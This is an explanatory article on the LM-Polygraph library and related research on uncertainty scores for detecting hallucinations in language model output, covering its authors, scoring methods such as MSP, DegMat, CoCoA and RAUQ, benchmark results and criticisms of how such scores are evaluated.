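# LM-Polygraph and Skoltech research on detecting unreliable language model output

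## LM-Polygraph, its authors and the case for uncertainty scores

LM-Polygraph is an open-source Python library that gives each answer from a large language model an uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues (2023) presented the library in the paper *LM-Polygraph* at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in Singapore in December 2023. They also released a benchmark for comparing scoring methods and a demonstration chat that showed a confidence figure beside each answer.

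They were mainly concerned with hallucinations, which are generated content that is false or unsupported by the evidence the model should rely on. A hallucinated sentence usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so readers can't spot it from the prose.

### One question in, one number out

The 2023 paper includes a complete example about ten lines long. The program loads BLOOMz-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters, selects a scoring method and passes in the question "Who is George Bush?" It returns the model's answer, "President of the United States", and an uncertainty of about −6.858. The example uses pointwise mutual information, which was one of the weaker methods in the team's own tests. Because the methods share one interface, the user can try another by changing one line.

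A user can learn almost nothing from −6.858 alone. Each method has its own scale, and some scales include negative values, so the score is meaningful only when compared with the same method's scores for other answers. Two men named George Bush have been president, and neither is in office now, so graders could also disagree about whether the answer is correct. Any test of an uncertainty score needs a rule for what counts as a bad answer, and the studies of LM-Polygraph use several.

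Individual scoring methods already existed, but *LM-Polygraph* describes the field as fragmented, with many studies that could not be compared. This is partly because uncertainty is harder to score for text than for classification. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a language model makes a separate prediction for every word or part of a word. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, and two answers can mean the same thing with few words in common. Researchers had dealt with these problems in different ways and on different data. The library's benchmark runs the methods on the same tasks with the same script; in 2023 these tasks were translation, summarisation and question answering. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) widened the benchmark to eleven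 datasets and added tests on single claims in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, whereas the first release had given valid estimates only for English output.

The library sorts its methods by the access they need. White-box methods require the model's probabilities, its internal states or the model itself. Black-box methods require only the text it produces, so they also work on a commercial model behind a web service. The 2023 paper lists 14 white-box and 5 black-box methods. The current page for version 0.5.0 on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, lists 28 and 9. Ten of these 37 methods can score a single claim inside a longer answer. The library now works with models from the Hugging Face repository and with any service that follows OpenAI's programming interface. It can generate text through vLLM, a faster inference engine, and includes examples for models that take images.

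The two kinds of access overlap because some web services return token probabilities along with the text. The package page shows a white-box method using these probabilities to run on GPT-4o.

In 2023, visitors to the LM-Polygraph demo chat could choose among open models of up to 13 billion parameters, or connect ChatGPT or GPT-4 with an access key, and then pick a scoring method. The package page now marks the demo as obsolete and unsupported, which leaves only the library, a tool for people who write code.

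### Who built it

Twelve people wrote the 2023 paper, most of them from institutions in Russia and the United Arab Emirates. In it, Ekaterina Fadeeva, Artem Vazhentsev, Sergey Petrakov and Alexander Panchenko list Skoltech, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Moscow, and all but Petrakov also list a second Russian institution. Artem Shelmanov, Maxim Panov and Timothy Baldwin list MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Roman Vashurin and Kirill Fedyanin list TII, the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi. The other three list HSE University in Moscow among their affiliations.

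According to his MBZUAI staff page, *Maxim Panov*, Panov was an assistant professor at Skoltech from 2018 and led its statistical machine learning group, and from 2022 he led a group at TII. Fedyanin joined Skoltech as a research engineer in 2019, and his work there included uncertainty estimation.

It is less clear when, or whether, Shelmanov was on Skoltech's staff. His personal page, *Dr. Artem Shelmanov / NLP Research Scientist*, describes him as a team leader at MBZUAI whose team created LM-Polygraph, and gives no dates for Skoltech. The news page of Skoltech's natural language processing group includes a 2019 workshop paper by Shelmanov, Panchenko and two others. Shelmanov also wrote *How certain is your Transformer?* (2021), an early paper on uncertainty in language models, with Fedyanin, Panchenko, Panov and others. The group's joint laboratory with the telecoms company MTS lists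 a 2022 survey that Shelmanov and Panchenko co-wrote. These records show joint work, but don't establish that Skoltech employed him.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) lists the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Technology" where the 2023 paper listed Skoltech, though Fadeeva and Petrakov still have skol.tech e-mail addresses. Vashurin and colleagues also list the Center as the affiliation of Vazhentsev, Petrakov and Panchenko. Skoltech's web page *Aleksander Panchenko* lists him as a full professor and head of its Natural Language Processing Laboratory.

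By 2026 much of the core team was at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. The programme entry for their *tutorial on uncertainty quantification for large language models* (2026) lists Panov, Shelmanov, Vashurin and Vazhentsev under MBZUAI, and Fadeeva under ETH Zurich.

### Signals and measures

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the token probability is the figure for the token that ends up in the answer. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of the whole answer:

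$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_L$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and each $p$ is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The simplest score in the library, maximum sequence probability (MSP), is one minus that product, or 0.64.

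With white-box access, a method can use more than the probabilities. In the workshop talk *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models*, Panov (2025) points to two further sources of information, hidden states and attention weights. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. Several newer methods are based on the idea that attention weights follow a different pattern when the output is false.

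Many of the methods also use a second, much smaller model for natural language inference (NLI), which labels one text as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards another. A program can use this model to recognise that "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" make the same statement, which it could easily miss by comparing only the words.

The obvious use of uncertainty scores is selective generation, which keeps answers with low uncertainty and passes the rest to a person or another system. Panov's talk illustrates this with a threshold of 0.3. "George Orwell", given as the author of *1984*, scores 0.12, so the user sees the answer. "Toronto", given as the capital of Canada, scores 0.58, so the user sees "I don't know" instead. In his illustration, keeping only the 70% of answers that pass raises accuracy from 80% to 95%.

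Of 200 questions, the model gets 160 right and 40 wrong. The system shows 140 of its answers, of which 133 are right and 7 wrong, and withholds the other 60. Even in an example chosen to show the method at its best, 27 of the withheld answers, nearly half, were correct. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with the burden of a referral, so Vashurin and colleagues stress fields such as healthcare, where errors have serious consequences.

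ROC-AUC and PR-AUC measure how well an uncertainty score separates good items from bad without fixing a threshold. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PR-AUC summarises the balance between precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) and recall (the share of bad items that are flagged) over all thresholds.

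PR-AUC takes more care to interpret, because random guessing scores about the share of bad items in the data, and that share varies. In the biographies that Fadeeva and colleagues collected for their 2024 study, 6% to 29% of the claims counted as hallucinations, meaning that a checking system or human annotators working from Wikipedia did not find them supported. A PR-AUC of 0.25 would be well above guessing if 6% of the claims were hallucinations, but below it if 29% were.

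### The argument for uncertainty scores

The team's case for uncertainty scores starts with the weaknesses of the alternatives. Developers can block outputs that contain forbidden words, run a classifier over the finished text, rewrite toxic passages, or train the model further on human preferences. In its 2023 paper, the team accepts that these methods are useful but argues that they can't be relied on to remove hallucinations. This is easy to accept for word filters, which would miss a wrong date of birth because it contains no forbidden word.

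Fact-checking is the more serious alternative to uncertainty scores. An external checker compares the answer with a search index, a knowledge base or another model, and it can catch the wrong answer "Toronto" directly. Vashurin and colleagues argue that these checkers cover a very narrow part of the problem and that knowledge bases are generally incomplete. They also think it is infeasible to build an efficient verifier for every task a language model might perform. A poor translation or a summary that misses the point may contain no checkable fact. An uncertainty score can be computed without a reference text, and the same program can score a translation, a summary or a reply about Canada.

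The approach rests on a stronger premise, which Fadeeva and colleagues stated in 2024, that a model's output already contains information about whether it is a hallucination and that uncertainty methods can extract it. This is an empirical claim that could be true to varying degrees. The first benchmark results were not encouraging, and the 2023 paper that packaged the methods called their scores "far away from perfect".

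Only some of the library's methods need little compute. The 2023 paper rates the compute required by each of its 19 methods, and seven are rated low. Four of those seven need access to training data, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model. The other three are MSP and two closely related methods, which all work from token probabilities. All five black-box methods, which run on any hosted model, are rated high because they generate several answers to every question. The current version adds a black-box method that needs little compute because it just asks the model to state its confidence.

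Users can combine uncertainty scores with external checks. Fadeeva and colleagues cite Varshney and others (2023), who check only the most uncertain parts of an answer against an external source. A score can be useful for choosing where to run this resource-intensive check even if it is too rough to show on its own whether the answer is correct.

The ethical considerations section of the 2024 paper cautions that its method "only reflects the internal model state". Refining the calculation cannot remove this limit. If the training text repeats often enough that Einstein failed mathematics at school, the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens of that sentence, repeated sampling produces the same story, and the model may well confirm it when asked. The uncertainty score is then low even though the claim is false. An external checker that consults a reliable biography would catch the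 error.

The library's name is also a little misleading here. The 2023 paper compares the software to a human polygraph, which uses hidden signals to show when not to trust the subject. But a polygraph is supposed to expose someone who knows the truth and conceals it, and in the Einstein case the model may contain nothing that conflicts with the false statement. A score would then have nothing to detect.

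Fadeeva and colleagues also caution that the method is of limited use for events after the end of the model's training data, and that variations in the prompt can cause it to give misleading results. They present it as a way to highlight risky passages for a human reader and say that it does not eliminate hallucinations.

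## Choosing and computing an uncertainty score for a whole answer

Some uncertainty scores take almost no time to compute, while others take several times as long as writing the answer. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for several methods on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Writing an answer and scoring it with MSP took 1.16 seconds on average. Methods that generate further answers for comparison took between 6 and 11 seconds, which is a long wait in a chat.

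### Token probabilities

The scores that need the least computation reuse the probabilities that the model already computes as it writes. MSP is one minus the product of these probabilities, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.64. Each further token shrinks the product, so MSP tends to rate long answers as more uncertain just because they are long. An answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each scores 0.65, about the same as the three-token answer, although the model had little doubt about any of its tokens.

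Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$U_{\text{perplexity}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln p_l\right)$$

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when every token had a probability of 1. The three-token answer has a perplexity of about 1.41 and the ten-token answer about 1.11, so perplexity separates the two answers, which MSP could not do.

But averaging can hide an error. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens, and nineteen of them have a probability of 0.99 while the last, a year, has a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is only 1.13, because the average includes nineteen tokens with high probability. MSP gives 0.92. Which score is better depends on whether errors in the task usually affect one token or are spread over the whole text.

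Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose:

$$U_{\text{entropy}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}H_l,\qquad H_l=-\sum_{v}P_l(v)\ln P_l(v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $P_l(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $l$. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy at that step is 0.69. If fifty other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 2.65. MSP and perplexity are the same in both cases. Computing the entropy requires the full distribution, so it can't be done with a web service that returns only the chosen token's probability.

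The score of −6.858 in the library's George Bush example comes from pointwise mutual information, a method related to these. It divides each token's probability without the question by its probability with the question, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. A score of −6.858 therefore means that the question made the answer's tokens about 950 times more probable on geometric average. This suggests that the answer responds to the question, though it could still be wrong.

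*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) describes three weaknesses of scores that use a single answer's probabilities. First, the model gives the probability of a particular wording, while the user cares about the meaning. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "Ottawa", 0.3 to "It's Ottawa" and 0.2 to "The capital is Ottawa", the most probable wording has an MSP uncertainty of 0.6, although 90% of the probability is on the right city. Second, the scores rely on the model being well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Third, a single answer does not show how the model's probability is spread across the other possible answers.

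### Distance from familiar examples

Density-based methods add little computation for each answer, but they need preparation. The user first runs a set of example texts through the model and records a hidden state $h$ for each. A program then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the hidden states vary around that mean. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is its distance from the centre, adjusted for this variation:

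$$U_{\text{MD}}=(h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the examples differ little. For typical chat models, Vashurin and colleagues recommend averaging the last hidden state over the generated tokens. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the text's distance to a large general collection, so that the score reflects how unusual the text is for the task rather than in general.

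These methods need training data because they measure distance from the centre of a set of examples. In principle, this means the data that trained the model, but the team's benchmark used only 1,000 examples from each task's training set. A company could do the same with a thousand typical customer questions if it also had access to the model's hidden states.

The distance measures how unusual a text is, which helps catch inputs from outside the system's intended subject. It is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. For example, the question about Canada's capital and the wrong answer "Toronto" are both ordinary. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) suggest that density methods may have done badly in their tests because a hallucinated answer still comes from the same model, so its hidden states need not look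 atypical. Fadeeva and colleagues had noted in 2023 that these methods also can't pick out ambiguous questions on a familiar subject.

The team's hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) addresses this gap by combining a density score, which responds to unfamiliar inputs, with a score from token probabilities, which responds to ambiguous ones. The two scores are on different scales, so if a Mahalanobis distance of several hundred were added to an MSP of 0.64, the MSP would barely affect the total. HUQ therefore uses ranks, meaning each item's position when the items are sorted by each score. It needs everything that both scores need, including the example data.

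### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model whether its answer is right. In P(True), which Kadavath and others proposed in 2022, the model first answers the question and then receives its own answer back with a request to judge it. The score uses the probability of the token "True" in the second reply:

$$U_{\text{P(True)}}=1-P(\text{“True”}\mid\text{question, answer})$$

This requires a second pass through the model, which is usually quicker than the first, but Fadeeva and colleagues warn that it still takes considerable time. If a web service doesn't provide token probabilities, a program can request the judgement repeatedly and count how often the reply is "True", though each repetition requires another call to the service.

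Stated-confidence methods need only the model's text output. In some of the library's versions, the model gives a confidence number with its answer, in a second turn, or after reasoning about the question. In another, the model picks an expression of confidence from a fixed list, and the program converts it to a number. For a model that returns only text, the single-turn versions require the least computation.

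Both approaches assume that a model can judge its own work. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) caution that such checks may inherit the model's biases. Model size may also matter, because they suspect that small models are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. And if a model states 90% confidence in most of its answers, that number can't be used to rank them.

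### Comparing several answers

Sample-diversity methods ask the model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and measure how much the answers differ. They assume that a model that can answer correctly will do so consistently. Xiao et al. (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and writing database queries, and found that it held widely.

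The simplest approach averages the negative log probability of the sampled answers, but this counts a change of wording as disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers go into one group if an NLI model judges that each entails the other. In the frequency-based form, the score is the entropy of the group sizes:

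$$U_{\text{SE}}=-\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{K}\ln\frac{n_m}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of sampled answers and $n_m$ is the number in group $m$. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

The score is in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers would score 0 if they all had the same meaning and about 2.30 if each had a different meaning. This form needs only the text of the answers, whereas the original form also needs token probabilities, because it replaces the fraction inside the logarithm with the total probability that the model gave to the answers in the group.

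Semantic entropy gives one score to the question. In the example, the score is 0.90 whether the user sees an answer from the group of six or the answer that is alone in its group, though these answers hardly deserve the same trust.

The degree matrix method (DegMat) avoids sorting answers into groups, and it can also score a single answer. It has three steps. The program collects $K$ answers. It then passes every pair to an NLI model, which returns a probability that one answer entails the other. Entailment can hold in one direction only ("He was born in Paris" entails "He was born in France"), so the program averages the two directions and enters the result in a $K\times K$ similarity matrix $S$. Finally it adds up each row. The sum for row $i$, written $D_{ii}$, is the total support that answer $i$ gets from the whole set, and the uncertainty is

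$$U_{\text{DegMat}}=1-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}D_{ii}$$

Suppose the NLI model gives 1 for any two of the ten answers above that are in the same group and 0 for any two in different groups. Counting each answer's match with itself, the six answers in the largest group have row sums of 6, the next three have 3 and the last has 1. These add up to 46, so the uncertainty is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. Dividing an answer's row sum by ten gives the confidence for that answer, which is 0.6 in the largest group and 0.1 for the last answer. Real NLI probabilities fall between 0 and 1, so answers that partly agree add a fraction to each other's row sums.

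DegMat needs only the text of the answers, and the user can run the NLI model locally. Nearly all the extra time DegMat takes is spent generating the answers, not comparing them with the NLI model. In the timing test, it took 6.40 seconds per answer, while a method that compares only the words took 6.11.

SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", uses token probabilities as well as samples. It starts by weighting each token by how much the meaning changes when a program deletes it. In "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", deleting "Ottawa" changes a great deal and deleting "The" changes almost nothing. With weights $w_l$ that add up to one, each sampled answer gets an adjusted probability:

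$$P'=\exp\left(\sum_{l}w_l\ln p_l\right)$$

SAR then raises the adjusted probability of each answer according to how similar the other answers are and how probable they are:

$$U_{\text{SAR}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\left(P'_k+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\neq k}g_{jk}P'_j\right)$$

The similarity of answers $j$ and $k$ is $g_{jk}$, and $t$ is a constant that sets how much support from similar answers counts. SAR was the slowest method in the timing test, at 10.71 seconds. Much of the extra time compared with DegMat probably comes from checking the effect of deleting each token in every sample.

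For cases like the Einstein story, where every sample repeats the same mistake, *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing the model's answers with those of other models of similar size. This helps only if the other models don't share the error. Disagreement can also mislead, because differences between ten poems on the same subject don't indicate an error.

### CoCoA: probability times disagreement

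A confident wording and a stable meaning are different kinds of evidence, and the team's CoCoA method (the name stands for "confidence and consistency-based approaches") multiplies the two. Its starting point is minimum Bayes risk, the expected loss from choosing one answer when the alternatives come from the model's own distribution. If any difference in wording counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is one minus the answer's probability, which is MSP. If the loss is instead one minus the similarity in meaning, the expected loss is the average disagreement with other answers. CoCoA uses the product:

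$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y)=u(y)\times\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-s(y,y_i)\bigr)$$

Here $u(y)$ is MSP, perplexity or token entropy for the answer $y$, the $y_i$ are $M$ sampled answers, and $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 computed by a separate language model. If an answer with an MSP uncertainty of 0.64 matches six of ten samples in meaning and has nothing in common with the rest, its CoCoA score is 0.64 × 0.4, or about 0.26. If it matches only one, the score is about 0.58.

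Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on question answering, translation and summarisation with three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is the share of the best possible gain in quality that a user gets by rejecting the most uncertain answers. A perfect score has a PRR of 1 and random rejection has 0. Some version of CoCoA came first for every model and task. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, with MSP as the probability part:

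| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Disagreement alone | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |

In the summarisation column, disagreement was almost useless alone, but multiplying MSP by it worked better than MSP alone. Adding the two did worse than multiplying them, and so did averaging disagreement over all pairs of samples instead of focusing on the answer being scored. However, if every sample repeats the same error, disagreement is zero, so multiplying makes the uncertainty score zero no matter how improbable the wording was.

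CoCoA needs token probabilities and repeated sampling, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it might require too much computation where speed is critical. The team's CoCoA Light avoids repeated sampling for each new answer. The developer samples repeatedly for a set of questions once, without needing their correct answers, and trains a small neural network to predict the disagreement from the model's hidden states. Each new answer then requires only one generation, and the table shows little loss of accuracy, but the user now needs access to hidden states.

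The benefit of the extra samples is less clear on other tasks. Agnimo and colleagues found that the MSP version of CoCoA and plain MSP ranked answers similarly, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 would mean identical orders.

### RAUQ: attention in a single pass

Recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification (RAUQ) gets its second signal from the model's attention weights, without generating further answers. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed that a few heads normally give a high weight to the token just before the current one, and that this weight drops when the model produces something false. When asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, Llama-3.1 8B answered that it was a falcon, but the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. The weight in one head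 fell sharply at the token "falcon". Most heads showed no such drop, and averaging over all of them largely hid the effect.

RAUQ therefore selects, in each layer, the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the answer. It then works through the answer and computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token:

$$c_1=p_1,\qquad c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

The attention weight from token $i$ to the previous token is $a_i$, and $\alpha$ balances the token's own probability against the confidence carried over from earlier tokens. The formula includes earlier confidence because a model can make an early mistake and then continue from it with high probabilities. The score for a layer is the average of $-\ln c_i$, and the final score is the highest layer score in the middle third of the model.

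The three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\alpha=0.2$ and an attention weight of 0.6 at the second and third tokens, the layer's score is 0.53. Lowering the third token's weight to 0.1 raises the score to 0.85, even though the token probabilities are unchanged.

The experiments covered twelve datasets and nine models. In the main comparison, which used four of these models, RAUQ had the best or second-best average PRR for each type of task. Its lead was sometimes small. With Gemma-2 9B, it beat the runner-up by 0.051 in translation and by 0.017 in summarisation. Running time is the stronger argument for RAUQ, which added 0.3% to the time per answer, while DegMat and semantic entropy added 450%. The main comparison did not include CoCoA, so these results do not show which of the team's two methods is more accurate.

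The team set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and to 0.9 for instruction-tuned models, where it also replaced the token's probability with a measure based on token entropy. RAUQ still had the best average on the two instruction-tuned models in the study, but the attention pattern that inspired the method contributes much less to its scores there, because the attention term has a weight of only 0.1. Most of the false answers with low RAUQ scores that the team examined were common misconceptions, like the story about Einstein and mathematics.

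Neither paper lists Skoltech as an affiliation. All the CoCoA authors give MBZUAI as theirs. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning version of the RAUQ paper lists MBZUAI, ETH Zurich, two Moscow organisations (AXXX and the Applied AI Institute) and one independent researcher.

### What each level of access allows

| What the user can get | Scores | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
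| Text only | Stated confidence | A few more words or a second turn |
| Text only | DegMat, frequency-based semantic entropy | Several more answers and NLI comparisons |
| Text and token probabilities | MSP, perplexity | Almost none |
| Text and token probabilities | P(True) | A second pass |
| Text and token probabilities | Original semantic entropy, SAR, CoCoA | Several more answers and comparisons |
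| Full internals | Mahalanobis distance, HUQ | Little, once fitted to example data |
| Full internals | RAUQ, CoCoA Light | Little, though CoCoA Light needs training first |

When only the model's text is available, a user can ask the model to assess its own answer, which takes little computation, or generate more samples, which takes more. For short factual answers, Agnimo and colleagues suggest starting with methods in DegMat's family that check for contradictions between samples.

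MSP needs only token probabilities, so it is the sensible first choice. A user can then try CoCoA on a few hundred answers of known quality to see whether it catches enough additional errors to justify generating the samples it needs. Users who run an open model themselves can also test RAUQ with almost no extra computation, but they should test it on the chat version they intend to use, since most of the published results are for base models.

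## Testing the scores and turning them into confidence figures

To test an uncertainty score, a user needs a set of answers whose quality is already known. A program removes the answer with the highest uncertainty, then the next, and after each step records the average quality of the answers that remain. If the score works, this average rises. PRR compares the rise with the best one possible:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

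Each $A$ is the mean of the averages recorded under one way of removing answers. The three ways are by score, at random, and in a perfect order that removes the worst answers first. Suppose the score ranks four answers for removal in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, where a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong answer has quality 0.

| Answers removed | Score | Perfect ordering | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
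| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.5 |

The PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57. The ROC-AUC of the same ordering is 0.75, because the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in three of the four pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation, whereas ROC-AUC needs a cut-off between good and bad. Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have chosen these cut-offs rather arbitrarily. But PRR also requires a choice of how many answers to remove. If the program in the example stops after removing two answers, the PRR drops from 0.57 to 0.25. Vashurin and colleagues stop after removing 50% of the answers when they test single datasets, while Agnimo and colleagues use the full range, so their PRRs are not directly comparable.

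### Results on the team's benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues tested scores for whole answers on seven datasets. Four contain questions: CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), TriviaQA, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8k (school mathematics problems). XSum contains news articles to summarise, and the other two contain French and German sentences to translate into English. The white-box tests used the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. For methods that need only text, the team used GPT-4o-mini and the chat versions of these two models.

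These are some of the PRRs for Mistral 7B. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another, and COMET is a trained model that rates translations.

| Dataset | Quality measure | MSP | DegMat | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
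| XSum | AlignScore | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| German to English | COMET | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| German to English | AlignScore | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

MSP did surprisingly well on questions, with an average PRR of 0.48 over the four question datasets. SAR had the same average but has to generate several extra answers. DegMat did slightly better than MSP when the model answered in its own words, but worse on multiple-choice questions, where answers are too short for samples to differ in informative ways. On summaries, MSP was hardly better than random.

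The team also pooled both models' outputs across all the datasets and grouped them by length. The PRR of MSP fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210, while DegMat's went from 0.64 to 0.63. Vashurin and colleagues therefore recommend token-probability methods for short answers and sample-diversity methods for long ones.

The direction of this result is credible, but the pooled figures overstate DegMat's performance. Its pooled PRR was 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters, yet with the same quality measure it never exceeded 0.31 on any single summarisation or translation dataset. Pooling probably explains much of the gap, because the summaries averaged below 0.1 on AlignScore and the translations above 0.8. An uncertainty score could do well just by rating summaries as more uncertain than translations, which would not help a company that only translates.

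P(True) was mostly no better than random. Its average PRR on questions was 0.03 with Stable LM and −0.03 with Mistral. The team thinks this may be due to the small size of these models. Stated confidence did best on multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4o-mini, its best version reached 0.44 on MMLU, against 0.32 for the best sample-diversity method. On TriviaQA, stated confidence scored lower than sample diversity, at 0.55 against 0.60.

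### The quality measure can decide the winner

In the German translation rows of the table, MSP beats DegMat when COMET measures quality but clearly loses when AlignScore does. The translations and uncertainty scores are the same in both rows, so the reversal comes from the choice of quality measure. Much of the published criticism of this field concerns this dependence on the measure. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that papers often do not state their criterion for correctness explicitly.

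The problem is worst when the uncertainty score and the quality measure share a bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows this for answer length. Many studies measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Ottawa" and the model writes "The capital city of Canada is Ottawa", only one of the seven words matches. The usual version of ROUGE-L then gives 0.25, which counts as wrong under the common cut-off of 0.5. MSP also tends to assign more uncertainty to the longer answer, so it is credited with catching an error even though the answer was right.

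Random grading mistakes would pull every method's ROC-AUC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, but a bias shared by the quality measure and an uncertainty method changes the ranking. Santilli and colleagues compared seven quality measures on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods under word-overlap measures but came last under language-model judges. They also had people grade 450 answers, and language-model judges, among which they include AlignScore, agreed best with the human grades. They suggest that length bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in the first LM-Polygraph paper.

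A researcher could also make a method look better by choosing the quality measure that favours it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, picked the most favourable measure for each method. Perplexity then came in the top three on 44% of the question datasets, against 12.5% when they averaged over several language-model judges. Using a single judge, even one chosen honestly, adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 in ROC-AUC, about as large as many of the differences between methods. They recommend using several judges with different prompts, adding tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests, and combining the results in an Elo rating, as used in chess.

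The team's 2024 benchmark already meets some of these criticisms. It uses AlignScore for free-form questions, and the MMLU and GSM8k answers can be marked right or wrong against a key. It also reports each method's average rank over the datasets. But it relies on a single automatic judge for free-form answers, and its results include no baseline that uses only the length of the answer. For summaries, it keeps ROUGE-L as a second measure to allow comparison with older work, and the choice of measure greatly affects the results. With Stable LM, a variant of pointwise mutual information had a PRR of 0.61 by ROUGE-L and 0.04 by AlignScore.

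### An outside test on hallucinations

A low-quality answer is not always a hallucination, so Agnimo and colleagues tested scores against explicit definitions of hallucination. They computed 46 uncertainty scores with LM-Polygraph for Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, on four tasks with different criteria:

- In RAGTruth, the model works from a supplied text. An answer is bad if human annotators marked any part of it as contradicting that text or lacking support in it, even if the statement is true.
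- In PreciseWikiQA, a short answer is bad if a language-model judge finds that it does not match the reference. The test leaves out refusals.
- In LongWiki, the judge checks each claim in a long answer against Wikipedia. The quality score combines the share of claims with support and the number of supported claims, relative to a target of 32.
- In NonExistentRefusal, the question is about something invented, and an answer is bad if the model plays along.

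The LongWiki criterion penalizes short answers as well as hallucination. An answer with ten claims, all supported, has a quality of 0.48 because it falls far short of 32 claims. The ROC-AUC test treats any quality below 0.5 as an error, so this answer would count as an error.

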